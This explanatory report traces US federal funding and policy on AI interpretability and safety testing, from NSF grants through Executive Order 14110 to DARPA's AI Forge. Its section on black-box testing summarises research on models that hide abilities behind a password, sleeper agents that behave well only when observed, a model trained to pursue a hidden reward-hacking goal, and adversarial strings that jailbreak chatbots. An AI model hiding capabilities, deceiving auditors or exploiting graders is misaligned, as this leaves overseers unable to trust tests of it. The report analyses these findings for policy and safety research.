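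Such an arrangement appeals to donors because $5 million helps to direct $20 million, and the recipients are established university groups. But the donor gains leverage only if NSF would otherwise have spent its $15 million on something less useful to the donor. If NSF would have funded much the same robotics and control research anyway, the donor has mostly added $5 million to it.

### The first eleven awards

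In 2023, NSF announced eleven projects worth $10.9 million in total and published a short summary of each. The table below counts each project once, under the main thing its researchers said they would build, prove or test. The last row uses a broader rule and would include any project whose summary mentioned reverse-engineering, inspecting or interpreting a model's internal workings, even as a minor aim.

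| Main aim | Lead universities | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervising or adapting a system while it runs | Princeton; Illinois and South Carolina; Pennsylvania and Berkeley | 3 |
| Verifying or stress-testing a system | Nebraska and Augusta; UCLA and Illinois; Virginia | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania | 2 |
| Coping with unusual inputs or conditions | Wisconsin; Virginia Tech and Berkeley | 2 |
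| Theory of safe generative AI | Harvard | 1 |
| Studying internal workings | None | 0 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Virginia Tech project, on power systems, also includes stress tests and could move up two rows. The title of Princeton's project mentions a "maximally-symbolic" safety supervisor, which suggests explicit rules that a person could read. Such a supervisor would be interpretable, but it would monitor a robot from outside and would not reveal what the robot's own network had learned.

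The count of zero is less debatable, but it rests on summaries of one or two sentences, which leave out secondary aims. Longer descriptions of three projects are consistent with it. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes methods for deciding whether the combined behavior of several learned components meets a safety requirement, such as not hitting a bicycle. The other two descriptions, from Illinois and Pennsylvania, are about control.

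NSF keeps reviews confidential and announced only the winners, so outsiders cannot tell whether it turned down proposals on internals or received hardly any. The list of winners does show which researchers the program reached. Many of them met with other AI safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. Alur, Durrett, Kress-Gazit and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* that most of the program's investigators came from control theory, formal methods or research on cyber-physical systems, which are computers that run physical equipment. People in those fields have spent decades proving properties of systems, so a call for end-to-end guarantees suited them well.

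### Guarantees that don't require looking inside

Many of the funded methods would work even if nobody ever understood the network. The Illinois team planned a system called "Data-enabled Simplex", named after an older control engineering design in which a simple, verified controller backs up a more capable one. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, describes a system that passes control between learned components and high-assurance ones. If a learned controller is about to fly a drone into a state from which the simple controller could not recover, the simple one takes over. Engineers need to know which states those are, but not why the learned controller was heading for one.

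One of the two Pennsylvania projects has "conformal" in its title. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose a network estimates a robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, and researchers measure its error in n situations where they know the true distance. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position

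k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the risk they will accept. With 99 measurements and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th error is 0.4 meters, then the next error will be at most 0.4 meters with a probability of at least 95%, so the robot can keep that much extra distance. The argument is simply that, if the new situation comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. It makes no difference how the network arrived at its estimate.

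This is a strong result for so little work. But it holds only for cases from the same source as the measurements, just as the bound from a run of failure-free tests does, so measurements from dry floors can't reliably predict what happens on wet ones. Alur and colleagues noted that such methods are brittle when conditions change.

The other Pennsylvania project addresses that problem. Its leader, Nikolai Matni, said in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) that his team would train a system on every difficulty the team could foresee, let the system detect unforeseen ones during use, and feed those back into the next design. He gave the example of a four-legged robot, which learns little about safety from hours of walking on flat ground but a great deal from slipping on a patch of oil. Matni was "okay with losing a few robots" in the process, which is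 reasonable in a test area, but comparable failures would not be acceptable with ambulances or benefit claims.

An account of the internals could help here. An engineer who knew that the robot estimates grip from the color of the floor could predict that it would slip on clear ice before any robot was lost. None of the eleven summaries describes this kind of work, although it is close to what NSF described in the solicitation.

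### What is known about the second round

The second deadline was January 16, 2024. Public descriptions of three projects that appear to come from that round allow a partial comparison, but not a count like the one above. NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES", so anyone with access to its award database could find the others.

| Lead university | Subject | Does it involve internals? |
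| --- | --- | --- |
| Georgia Tech | Combining two kinds of learning for control | No |
| Purdue | "Whitebox" testing and repair of self-driving cars | Perhaps |
| Delaware | Image models that are right for the right reasons | Partly |

The Georgia Tech team received $400,000 and planned to use control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. The abstract on CPS-VO, a website for research on cyber-physical systems, follows the solicitation almost word for word on extreme events and the limits of fixed test sets. An applicant can evidently adopt NSF's language about why safety matters while choosing a method unrelated to internal logic.

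Purdue's project is harder to classify. In software engineering, "whitebox" testing means that the tester can examine the program's inner parts. A self-driving car has separate modules for tasks such as seeing, predicting and steering, and a tester might look only at what one module passes to the next. That would show which module caused a near collision, but not why the module erred. The short abstract doesn't make clear whether the team plans to look inside the modules or only at what passes between them.

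The Delaware project came closest to matching the sentence about internal logic. Peng, Shi and Yang's *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle* describes work on a car's models, hardware and operating system together. The project is probably from the second round, since it isn't among the first eleven. The researchers want the models' predictions to have "valid rationales". A network that recognizes an ambulance by the hospital behind it has learned the same kind of shortcut as one that recognizes cows by the grass. Participants at the 2025 workshop thought such a model should count as unsafe even when its answers are correct.

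To train networks out of this, the Delaware group built a data set of more than 4,000 distinct reasons for the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The reasons are organized into attributes and sub-attributes. The group also released a training method that rewards a model for getting both the label and the reasons right. Another of its tools, ORCA, predicts when a classifier is about to fail. It ranks concepts that people can recognize by how strongly a picture activates them. If a model answered "ambulance" but windows and brickwork ranked above wheels and sirens, there would be reason to doubt the answer.

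The results are published, with code that others can use. The researchers supply the list of possible reasons in advance, so the method does not reverse-engineer the network. If a network relies on something that isn't on the list, such as a watermark in the corner of certain photographs, the method cannot identify it. ImageNet also differs greatly from real conditions such as a street at night. The work is still notable within this program because it checks how a model reached its answer as well as whether the answer was right.

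### Why the program is archived

NSF's program page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is marked "Archived" and gives no reason. NSF held the two rounds it had planned, and the call then expired. HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a copy of the federal grant listing, gives an archive date of February 15, 2024, 30 days after the last deadline. This suggests that the program was not one of the many Biden-era AI policies that the Trump administration ended in 2025.

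It remains unclear why NSF did not issue another one, as the workshop participants clearly hoped it would. Alur and colleagues argued that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, and that government should therefore fund academic work on it. This argument is persuasive for the safety of hospital robots, for example, but somewhat weaker for mechanistic interpretability, because AI companies employ many of the field's researchers and publish a good deal of what they find.

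The workshop report also has a short, fairly cautious section on interpretability. It expresses hope that finding the "circuits" inside a language model that lead to harmful behavior would help defenders, but acknowledges that an attacker could use the same knowledge to aim an attack more precisely. It adds that the work still requires a high level of expertise, that studies are sometimes limited to toy examples, and that findings may not carry over from one model to another. The section appears in the part of the report about attacks and defenses, even though NSF had excluded that subject from the original program.

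### Shared access to the inside of large models

In 2024 NSF instead funded equipment and software that would let others study the internals of AI models. It gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, according to the university's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. Northeastern computer scientist David Bau leads the project.

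The Fabric addresses a practical obstacle to examining large models, even those whose developers publish the weights. A model with 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. A typical data-center chip at the time of the grant held 80 gigabytes, so a university group would need at least eleven just to load the model. Renting access from a company is cheap, but the company's service returns only the model's answer, not its internal quantities.

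According to the award abstract, which HigherGov reproduces, the project has three parts. The first is a set of large open models running on Delta AI, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois, where many scientists can share the same capacity. The second is an open-source software library for writing experiments that read or change a model's computations as it runs. The same experiment can run on a small model on the scientist's own computer and on a large one on Delta AI. The third is training, provided through a network of 63 universities and colleges.

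A common experiment of this kind is to move a piece of one computation into another. Suppose a researcher gives a model an unfinished sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and it predicts "Paris" with probability 0.91. For the same sentence about the Colosseum, the probability of "Paris" is 0.01. The researcher now runs the Colosseum sentence again. This time, when the model reaches a certain layer, the software replaces the internal vector for the landmark with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.73, the swap has restored

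(0.73 − 0.01) / (0.91 − 0.01) = 80%

of the difference. The information about which landmark the sentence mentions must therefore pass largely through that vector. By repeating the swap at every layer, the researcher can trace where the model looks up the city. Nobody could do this through a chat window, since it depends on reaching into the computation halfway through.

The agreement runs from May 2024 to April 2028. By August 2025 NSF had committed $6.2 million, up from $1.6 million at the start. NSF was releasing the money in stages and nearly three years were left, so the remaining $2.8 million is not evidence of a cut. The award record covers plans and payments but has no information on how many scientists have used the Fabric or what they have found.

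The Fabric hosts open models, so even with more funding it couldn't be used to look inside a commercial model whose developer keeps the weights private. Findings about open models may apply to closed ones, but someone with access to the closed models would have to check. For a federal agency that buys a closed model, the Fabric could at best supply methods and trained people.

Even so, this grant is nearly as large as the whole first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and its sole purpose is to study how models work inside. NSF quoted Bau as calling the mechanisms behind language models "one of the most pressing mysteries facing scientists today". The project addressed a scientific question and needed no end-to-end guarantee, which is probably why it could study internals much more directly than the safety program did.

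### Smaller grants, 2023 to 2026

NSF has also supported interpretability through its ordinary grants, for which professors propose their own subjects. In September 2023, Kevin Moran and Ziyu Yao of George Mason University were about to receive funding to explain the predictions of language models for computer code (*Moran and Yao to study interpretability for neural language models* (2023)). Peng, who leads the Delaware driving project, got a separate $599,000 for models that can justify their conclusions scientifically (London, *Xi Peng develops AI that thinks and reasons like scientists* (2024)). OpenGrants, a database of awards, lists $650,000 for a team at the University of California, Irvine, designing networks with "transparent decision-making" for self-driving cars and automated insulin delivery.

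The foundation's joint effort with the Department of Energy in 2024 also aimed to increase the "privacy and interpretability of learned models", one of five goals listed by Drexel Magazine. Privacy and interpretability can conflict, because a tool that reveals what a model has learned may also reveal the personal data it learned from.

The clearest recent case is Yao's July 2026 award of a further $674,100 over five years, this time explicitly for mechanistic interpretability. In George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026), Yao says that people use language models every day but "have very limited understanding of how they actually work". The award comes to about $135,000 a year, roughly enough for one or two doctoral students. It shows that NSF was still funding new work on the internals of models a year and a half into the Trump administration,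 when the agency was also involved in AI Forge, a defense research program. A few awards can't show whether NSF's total spending on the subject has gone up or down.

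## Executive Order 14110: testing models from outside

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 eight months after NSF invited proposals for inspecting the internal logic of models. The words "interpretability" and "explainability" do not appear in the order, which is 36 pages long in the Federal Register. Biden relied mainly on testing models from outside, by giving them inputs and judging the outputs.

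### What the order contains on understanding models

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) says the government has to address the most pressing security risks "while navigating AI's opacity and complexity". Navigating opacity is different from reducing it, and Biden gave no agency the job of reducing it. The order uses the word "understand" several times, but it refers to understanding a risk, a law or AI's effect on science, never how a model works inside.

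A few provisions come closer:

| Who acts | What the order calls for | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Agriculture | Guidance so that states can audit and correct "the logic used to arrive at an individual decision" on benefits | Required within 180 days |
| Department of Health and Human Services | A plan for states covering notice, checks for unjust denials, and appeals to a person | Required within 180 days |
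| Independent regulators | Clearer expectations about transparency and companies' "ability to explain their use of AI models" | Encouraged |
| OMB | Minimum practices for agencies' own AI, including notice and human review | Required within 150 days |

The Agriculture provision is the strongest. If a state used a neural network to decide who gets food assistance, an official hearing an appeal would need some account of how the network reached its decision. But the department could only issue guidance, and the provision also covers systems built from handwritten rules, whose logic anyone can read. The disputes in Idaho and Arkansas were about Medicaid, which the health department oversees, and that department's list has no item on auditing logic.

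The provision for regulators is weaker than it looks, because a bank can explain its *use* of a model ("we screen applications with it, and a person reviews the rejections") without knowing why the model rejected any applicant.

In the OMB provision, Biden drew on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House had published a year earlier. One of the blueprint's five principles is "notice and explanation", but the order's list of practices includes notice and not explanation.

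### Reports on the largest models

Biden made his one direct demand on AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. The Commerce Department had 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers search for flaws, often by acting as attackers would.

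Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The smallest computing cluster that had to be reported under the order could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, so it would have taken about 12 days at full capacity to reach the threshold. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, took about a fifth as many operations as the threshold.

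The order required companies to report test results, but not to run any tests. Before NIST issued guidance, a company had to report the results of any red-teaming it had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order also gave nobody the power to block a release.

Other agencies had to improve the tests. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and a companion to its risk framework, which became the generative AI profile. The Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. OMB issued M-24-10, its rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, 150 days after the order.

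The order covers model weights as property to protect or publish. Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public on models whose weights anyone can download, including their benefits for safety research. This is the closest the order comes to interpretability research, because outside researchers can't examine a network's internals without its weights.

### What a black-box test can show

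In a black-box test, the examiner chooses inputs and observes outputs but doesn't see the weights or the intermediate quantities. Most red-teaming works this way, although the order's definition of red-teaming mentions collaboration with developers and would allow a red team to look inside the model.

A positive result is strong evidence. If a model writes working code to break into a server, it can do so, and evaluators don't need to understand its internals to establish that. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the output can be the same whether the model lacks the skill, has the skill but refuses, needs a better prompt or better tools, or recognized the test and deliberately underperformed.

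Examiners can separate some of these explanations by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability without the password. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it requires more access than a chat window gives, but the examiner doesn't have to understand what the weights do.

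Testing can also miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of catching it. If the public then has ten million conversations a day with the model, the failure will occur about ten times a day. Red teams search for failures deliberately, which works better than random testing, but only in the areas they think to check.

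### Why testing was a sensible choice in 2023

Companies were already red-teaming models in 2023, but interpretability researchers had nothing comparable to offer for large models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien, Conmy and colleagues, gave one of the most complete accounts of a mechanism in a language model. It explained how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and traced this one skill to 26 components of a model with about 124 million parameters. A model with 20 billion parameters, around the smallest the order could cover, is 160 times larger and has many skills. An official who demanded a mechanistic account of such a model would have received either nothing or an account nobody could check.

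Tests also measure the risk that most worried the government. A criminal who wants help with a weapon usually uses the same kind of interface as a tester, so tests should measure what a persistent stranger can get the model to produce. A company can also allow such tests without sharing its weights, which it has good reason to keep secret.

### What testing alone misses

A test finds only the behavior it provokes. This matters most for deception. Biden's order defines dual-use models to include those that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model that behaves well only when it seems to be under observation would pass a black-box test. *Sleeper Agents* later described models built with a similar flaw, which safety training didn't remove.

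Access to a model's internals made for better tests even though nobody could fully explain how the model worked. In July 2023, three months before the order, Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used the gradients of open models, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, to find strings of characters that made the models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024) argued more generally that auditors should have the weights as well as information about how developers had built the system.

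The most direct comparison came after the revocation, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to score well with the software that graded its answers, even by exploiting biases such as one toward recipes containing chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams is a small sample, and the data may have helped as much as the weights. Still, a regulator limited to queries would have had the same access as the team that failed.

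On balance, Biden was right to rely on tests, but he could have asked for more with little extra work. Companies already had to file reports, and the order could have required them to say whether anyone had examined the model's internals and what they found. NIST's guidelines could have covered how much access an examiner needs. NSF's solicitation shows that the idea was already circulating in the government.

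### One sentence in the 2024 memorandum

The order also called for a national security memorandum on AI, and Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, did mention interpretability, once. He directed eight organizations to "prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness", as appropriate:

- the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security;
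- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence;
- NSF;
- the National Security Agency;
- the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

The agencies had to give priority to safety research, which "may include research on interpretability, formal methods, privacy enhancing technologies" and several other subjects. Any agency could have complied without funding interpretability research. The provision set no deadline and provided no money.

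The instructions on testing were much firmer. NIST's AI Safety Institute had 180 days to pursue voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The Department of Energy had to evaluate a model's nuclear knowledge within 30 days of receiving it, both as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning. Biden also wanted the institute to report each year, including on whether its testing methods were adequate. A discussion of the limits of black-box tests would have fit naturally in that report.

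Some results of the testing instructions are visible. By the end of 2024, the institute and its British counterpart had published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The first evaluation can't be attributed to the memorandum, because Anthropic released that model two days before Biden signed it.

Any result of the interpretability sentence is harder to trace. Most of the eight organizations, but not NSF or Homeland Security, had to report to the president on their work, and the memorandum did not require anyone to publish the reports. The first reports were due in July 2025, six months into the next administration. NSF funded interpretability research after the memorandum, but it had also done so before.

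### What ended in January 2025

President Trump revoked the order, along with 77 other actions, on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required his advisers to identify anything agencies had done under the old order that might conflict with a policy of enhancing American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as appropriate, and offer every exemption the law allowed until they finished.

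Much of the work was already complete. Shaundra Watson of the trade group Business Software Alliance told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that finished reports and recommendations would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them. But the companies' duty to submit safety test results ended immediately.

| Output | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Developers' reports on their largest models | Ended with the revocation |
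| M-24-10 and M-24-18, on using and buying AI | OMB replaced both in April 2025 |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Survived; a 2025 Texas law refers to it |
| Shared computing for researchers (the NAIRR pilot) | Survived; the 2025 plan recommended building on it |
| Government tests of models before release | Survived as a voluntary program |
| National security memorandum | Stayed in force until June 2026 |

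The revocation's effect on formal regulations was less clear. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* listed a health department rule on algorithm transparency among those that might be affected. The department had proposed that rule in April 2023, before the order was issued, so the rule's legal basis didn't depend on the order.

The order's reporting requirement ended, but testing before release continued, partly for legal reasons. The Conference Board, a business research group, noted that the AI Safety Institute had a legal foundation separate from the order. The institute became CAISI in 2025, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.

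In June 2026, Trump also replaced the national security memorandum. In the new memorandum, the White House gave research priority to reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, and did not mention interpretability. It defined steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system". Despite the word "internal", this need not involve interpretability, because developers routinely shape a model's behavior through training without understanding its internals.

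That same month, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which companies may give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The administration finalized the testing framework in August but didn't publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). Without the text, outsiders also can't check whether examiners may inspect a model's weights or only query it.

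## Interpretability as a defense research goal: the 2025 AI Action Plan and AI Forge

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, gave interpretability its own heading and a lead agency. The earlier research plans had given it neither. The reason for the change was military. In June 2026, DARPA, NSF and CAISI launched AI Forge, a program based on that passage. By that autumn, AI Forge had a research agenda, an administrator and interest from well over a hundred universities, but no award had been publicly announced.

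### From unexplained outputs to military use

The passage, "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", contains a five-sentence argument and three recommendations. In AGORA's copy, the White House says "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", so developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular output. This can make a system's behavior hard to predict, which makes the system hard to use in defense, national security and other work where lives are at stake. The White House concludes that breakthroughs would let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in high-stakes national security work.

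It is true that people often can't explain an AI model's outputs. It is less certain that this makes the outputs hard to predict, because people can often predict things they can't explain. Testers, for example, estimate an image classifier's error rate from past pictures. Such estimates fail when the pictures change, as they do in war because of smoke, new camouflage and an enemy looking for the classifier's mistakes. An engineer who knew that the classifier relied on earth walls to recognize missile launchers could predict its errors at a kind of site nobody had photographed yet. The argument for interpretability is therefore strongest in defense, where the tests are least like the eventual use.

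The main beneficiary of interpretability in the 2025 plan is a government that wants to use more AI, whereas in 2016 the National Science and Technology Council wanted explanations for doctors and for people checking decisions for bias. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House blamed slow adoption in sectors such as health care partly on "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology", but the remedies it listed there were test sites, national standards and productivity measurements, not interpretability.

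The passage also covers AI control, which means techniques for making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and adversarial robustness, which means a system's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack.

The White House recommended these actions:

- DARPA would lead a technology development program in all three fields, with CAISI and NSF.
- The next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan would give the three fields priority.
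- The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners would coordinate a hackathon, in which American academics would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities".

None of them comes with a budget or a deadline.

### Who put it there?

Nobody has said publicly who proposed the passage. Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, a newsletter post by one of the drafters, credits the plan to three officials: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. The post describes months of research and writing across the government.

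According to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing for a hearing with Kratsios, the plan incorporates feedback from more than 10,000 public comments. Some commenters surely asked for interpretability research, but that wouldn't show that the drafters took the idea from them. The committee also noted that the plan overlaps with a December 2024 House task force report, giving access to computing, AI education in schools and evaluations as examples.

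The drafters could have found the idea in plenty of other places. NSF had asked for ways to inspect the internal logic of models in 2023, and President Biden's national security memorandum had named interpretability in 2024. Anthropic, which does a good deal of interpretability research, commended the passage after it was published, according to Blockchain News' *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Bolster US Leadership*, though that is little evidence that the company influenced it.

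The evidence that the passage influenced the program is much clearer. DARPA quoted the recommendation word for word in its AI Forge report and wrote that it had also drawn on conversations with the people who wrote the plan.

### Eight companies and fifteen challenges

DARPA, NSF and CAISI held a workshop in January 2026, about six months after the plan came out. According to *AI Forge*, DARPA's research agenda for the program, the participants included eight frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models), chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. They agreed on a list of research challenges.

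Universities are to do the research, but that account of the workshop doesn't mention them. The builders and buyers of AI chose the questions, which should keep academics from working on problems that no operator has. It could also leave gaps, since a company has little reason to suggest a question whose answer might make its own product look bad.

On June 1, 2026, DARPA published the agenda and gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the launch announcement, lists 15 challenges, five for each of the three fields, and says they will be revisited every six months. NSF published largely the same text, in which Erwin Gianchandani, an NSF assistant director, said the program would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". That is an odd description of research on understanding and controlling AI, but it fits the plan's reasoning that understanding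 AI matters because it allows more use of it.

DARPA justifies spending public money by arguing that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff. This argument is convincing for problems such as building an AI agent that has to work across several levels of classified information, but less so for interpretability, which AI companies already study. The companies probably wouldn't test unprompted whether their methods help a soldier or an intelligence analyst, and DARPA built the interpretability part of the agenda around that question.

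### "Operational interpretability"

The agenda defines interpretability as the science of helping people understand how AI systems behave, what they decide and what effects they have. Its goal is to move beyond "explanations in routine settings" to what DARPA calls operational interpretability. The agenda does not define this term in one sentence, but the requirements are fairly clear. Methods must work at scale, be verifiable, suit the particular user's job, and be shown to work on benchmarks that resemble real missions. They should enable personnel to understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty, anticipate its failures, and intervene.

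The test of an explanation is what someone can do with it. Suppose the invented classifier that mistook a water tanker for a missile launcher labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 40 wrong, and the staff have time to recheck 50. If they recheck the 50 labels with the lowest confidence scores, they find 15 of the mistakes. If they instead use a tool that examines the network's internals and picks the 50 labels that depend most on the surroundings rather than the vehicle, they find 30. The tool doubles the number of mistakes they catch for the same work, and they don't need to understand the network's internals to use it. If the tool's 50 labels had also included only 15 mistakes, it would have no operational value on this test, even if scientists learned a lot from it.

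DARPA's earlier Explainable AI program also measured what users could do. The new agenda adds internal mechanisms, auditing and long sequences of actions. "Interpretability" therefore has a much broader meaning here than in the Action Plan, where the stated problem was "inner workings", or in the House committee's briefing, which describes it as "understanding how AI systems work".

### Five challenges, one of which requires looking inside

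| Challenge | What DARPA wants | Does it involve the model's internals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal interpretability | Show which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how they will behave under stress | Yes, necessarily |
| Long-horizon failures | Find the root cause of a failure that comes after many steps | No, by definition |
| Automated interpretability | Generate verified explanations for different users, from text, images, sound and other sensors | It may |
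| Agents | Trace how an agent forms goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory | Probably in part |
| Scientific discovery | Judge whether AI-made science is correct and reproducible | It need not |

The challenge on causal interpretability essentially describes mechanistic interpretability, though DARPA doesn't use that term. DARPA criticizes many current methods for showing only that a feature "mattered", which is a correlation. For years, researchers have tested for causes by switching off units in a model, but only for selected behaviors. DARPA wants to turn these experiments into a diagnostic tool that operators can use to predict and audit a model's behavior, including when its logic shifts during a mission. It also suggests examining models trained on scientific data for concepts people haven't discovered yet.

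Doing this by hand doesn't scale, so one of the challenges is to automate it. Software would turn a model's raw behavior into explanations for each kind of user and keep doing so as models and missions change. The agenda warns that such software could encourage too much trust and produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives," which fairly describes what Chen and colleagues found when models wrote out their own reasoning. DARPA therefore wants continuous verification. One way to verify an explanation would be to change whatever it names as the cause and check that the output changes too. But if the checker is another AI model, it may be wrong about the same cases as the model it checks.

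Interpreting an agent means explaining why it took a series of actions, rather than why a model produced a word. If an agent that schedules cargo flights cancels one, the reason may be a note it saved to its memory a week earlier. DARPA suggests looking for behavioral "fingerprints" of common failures and for ways to trace odd behavior to a particular part of training. It also wants to reconstruct an agent's internal state, which can't be fully recovered from a log of its actions.

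### Two challenges that stretch the word

The goal of the challenge on long-horizon failures is to find root causes "without access to model internals", so its results can't explain the model's internal mechanism. Investigators can still find useful evidence about what caused a failure. Suppose an agent that manages fuel deliveries takes 200 steps over a week and sends a shipment to the wrong base at step 180. The investigators can't see the model's weights, but they can query the model and have saved the agent's working state at every step.

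They restart a copy 20 times from step 100. If it makes the same mistake in 16 runs, the cause probably came before step 100. If it makes the mistake once, the cause probably came later. They can narrow 200 steps to one in about eight rounds, or 160 runs, by halving the range each time. Say they arrive at step 37, where the agent read an email containing an out-of-date name for the base. They correct the email and run the copy again from there. The failure rate drops from 80% to 5%, so the email accounts for 75 percentage points of the risk.

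Others can test this attribution, which is what DARPA asks for. But the search can go wrong if two early events caused the failure together, and nobody can rerun a week of replies from real people. It also does not explain why the agent trusted an old email over a current map. The result is closer to traceability, or to an air accident report, than to interpretability as machine-learning researchers use the word.

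There is still a good reason to fund it. Agencies buy many of their models from companies that keep the weights private, so when a purchased agent fails, this kind of investigation may be the only one they can do.

Scientific discovery is the odder inclusion. DARPA wants to know how people can evaluate an AI system's research once the system is better at the subject than they are, but checking a result is different from understanding the system that produced it. A program can verify a formal proof line by line without any information about the model that wrote it. Chemists can make a compound that a model proposed and measure whether it works without learning how the model arrived at it.

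DARPA aims to produce a "traceable evidence package" that identifies errors in the AI's work and combines uncertain judgments from people and machines. This would be valuable, especially where experiments take years. But it fits better with evaluation than with interpretability, and the Action Plan covers evaluation separately, with its own recommendations.

The labels affect which research gets funded. A team could win an interpretability award by working on either of these challenges without studying a model's internal workings.

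### How a university gets an award

According to *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* (2026), by the consultancy EverGlade, DARPA expects each project, which it calls a Project Venture, to cost about $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. It expects to make several awards a year. Each university could submit only one response to the June request, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

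Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the program. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's online platform, lists 129 participating institutions and describes how the program works. Riverside sends the institutions a call for proposals. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge. A governing council picks some of the teams to present at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates subcontracts with them. After 12 months, the winning teams demonstrate their results to the council.

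In the first cycle, funding was limited to $1.5 million per project, including labor and overhead. Cloud computing is funded in addition, with no fixed limit. The lead researcher has to be a citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. National laboratories can't take part. Teams should release their work under a permissive open-source license.

Government sponsors include the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command, IARPA and the Pentagon's chief AI office. Their involvement is sensible because organizations that might use a tool get to see it early, and very little from DARPA's earlier program reached operational use.

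As of August 2026, GovSignals listed no active projects or published outcomes, and DARPA's program page named no winners in October. No award announcement or spending figure had surfaced by early December, although Riverside could have signed subcontracts without publicizing them. The pace isn't alarming for a program that opened in June, but nearly a year and a half after the White House called for breakthroughs, the visible results are a research agenda and a competition.

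Even once there are awards, their total will be a poor measure of support for interpretability alone, because each team picks a single challenge and ten of the 15 are about control or robustness.

### The hackathon and the missing research plan

There is no public sign that the hackathon took place. Breaking Defense had compared the idea to "Hack the Pentagon", a 2016 competition in which the Defense Department invited outsiders to attack its systems and report what they found. That format works well for security flaws because a break-in is easy to recognize. It is less clear how contestants would test for "transparency", the first item on the White House's list, because nobody has agreed on how to tell when a system lacks it.

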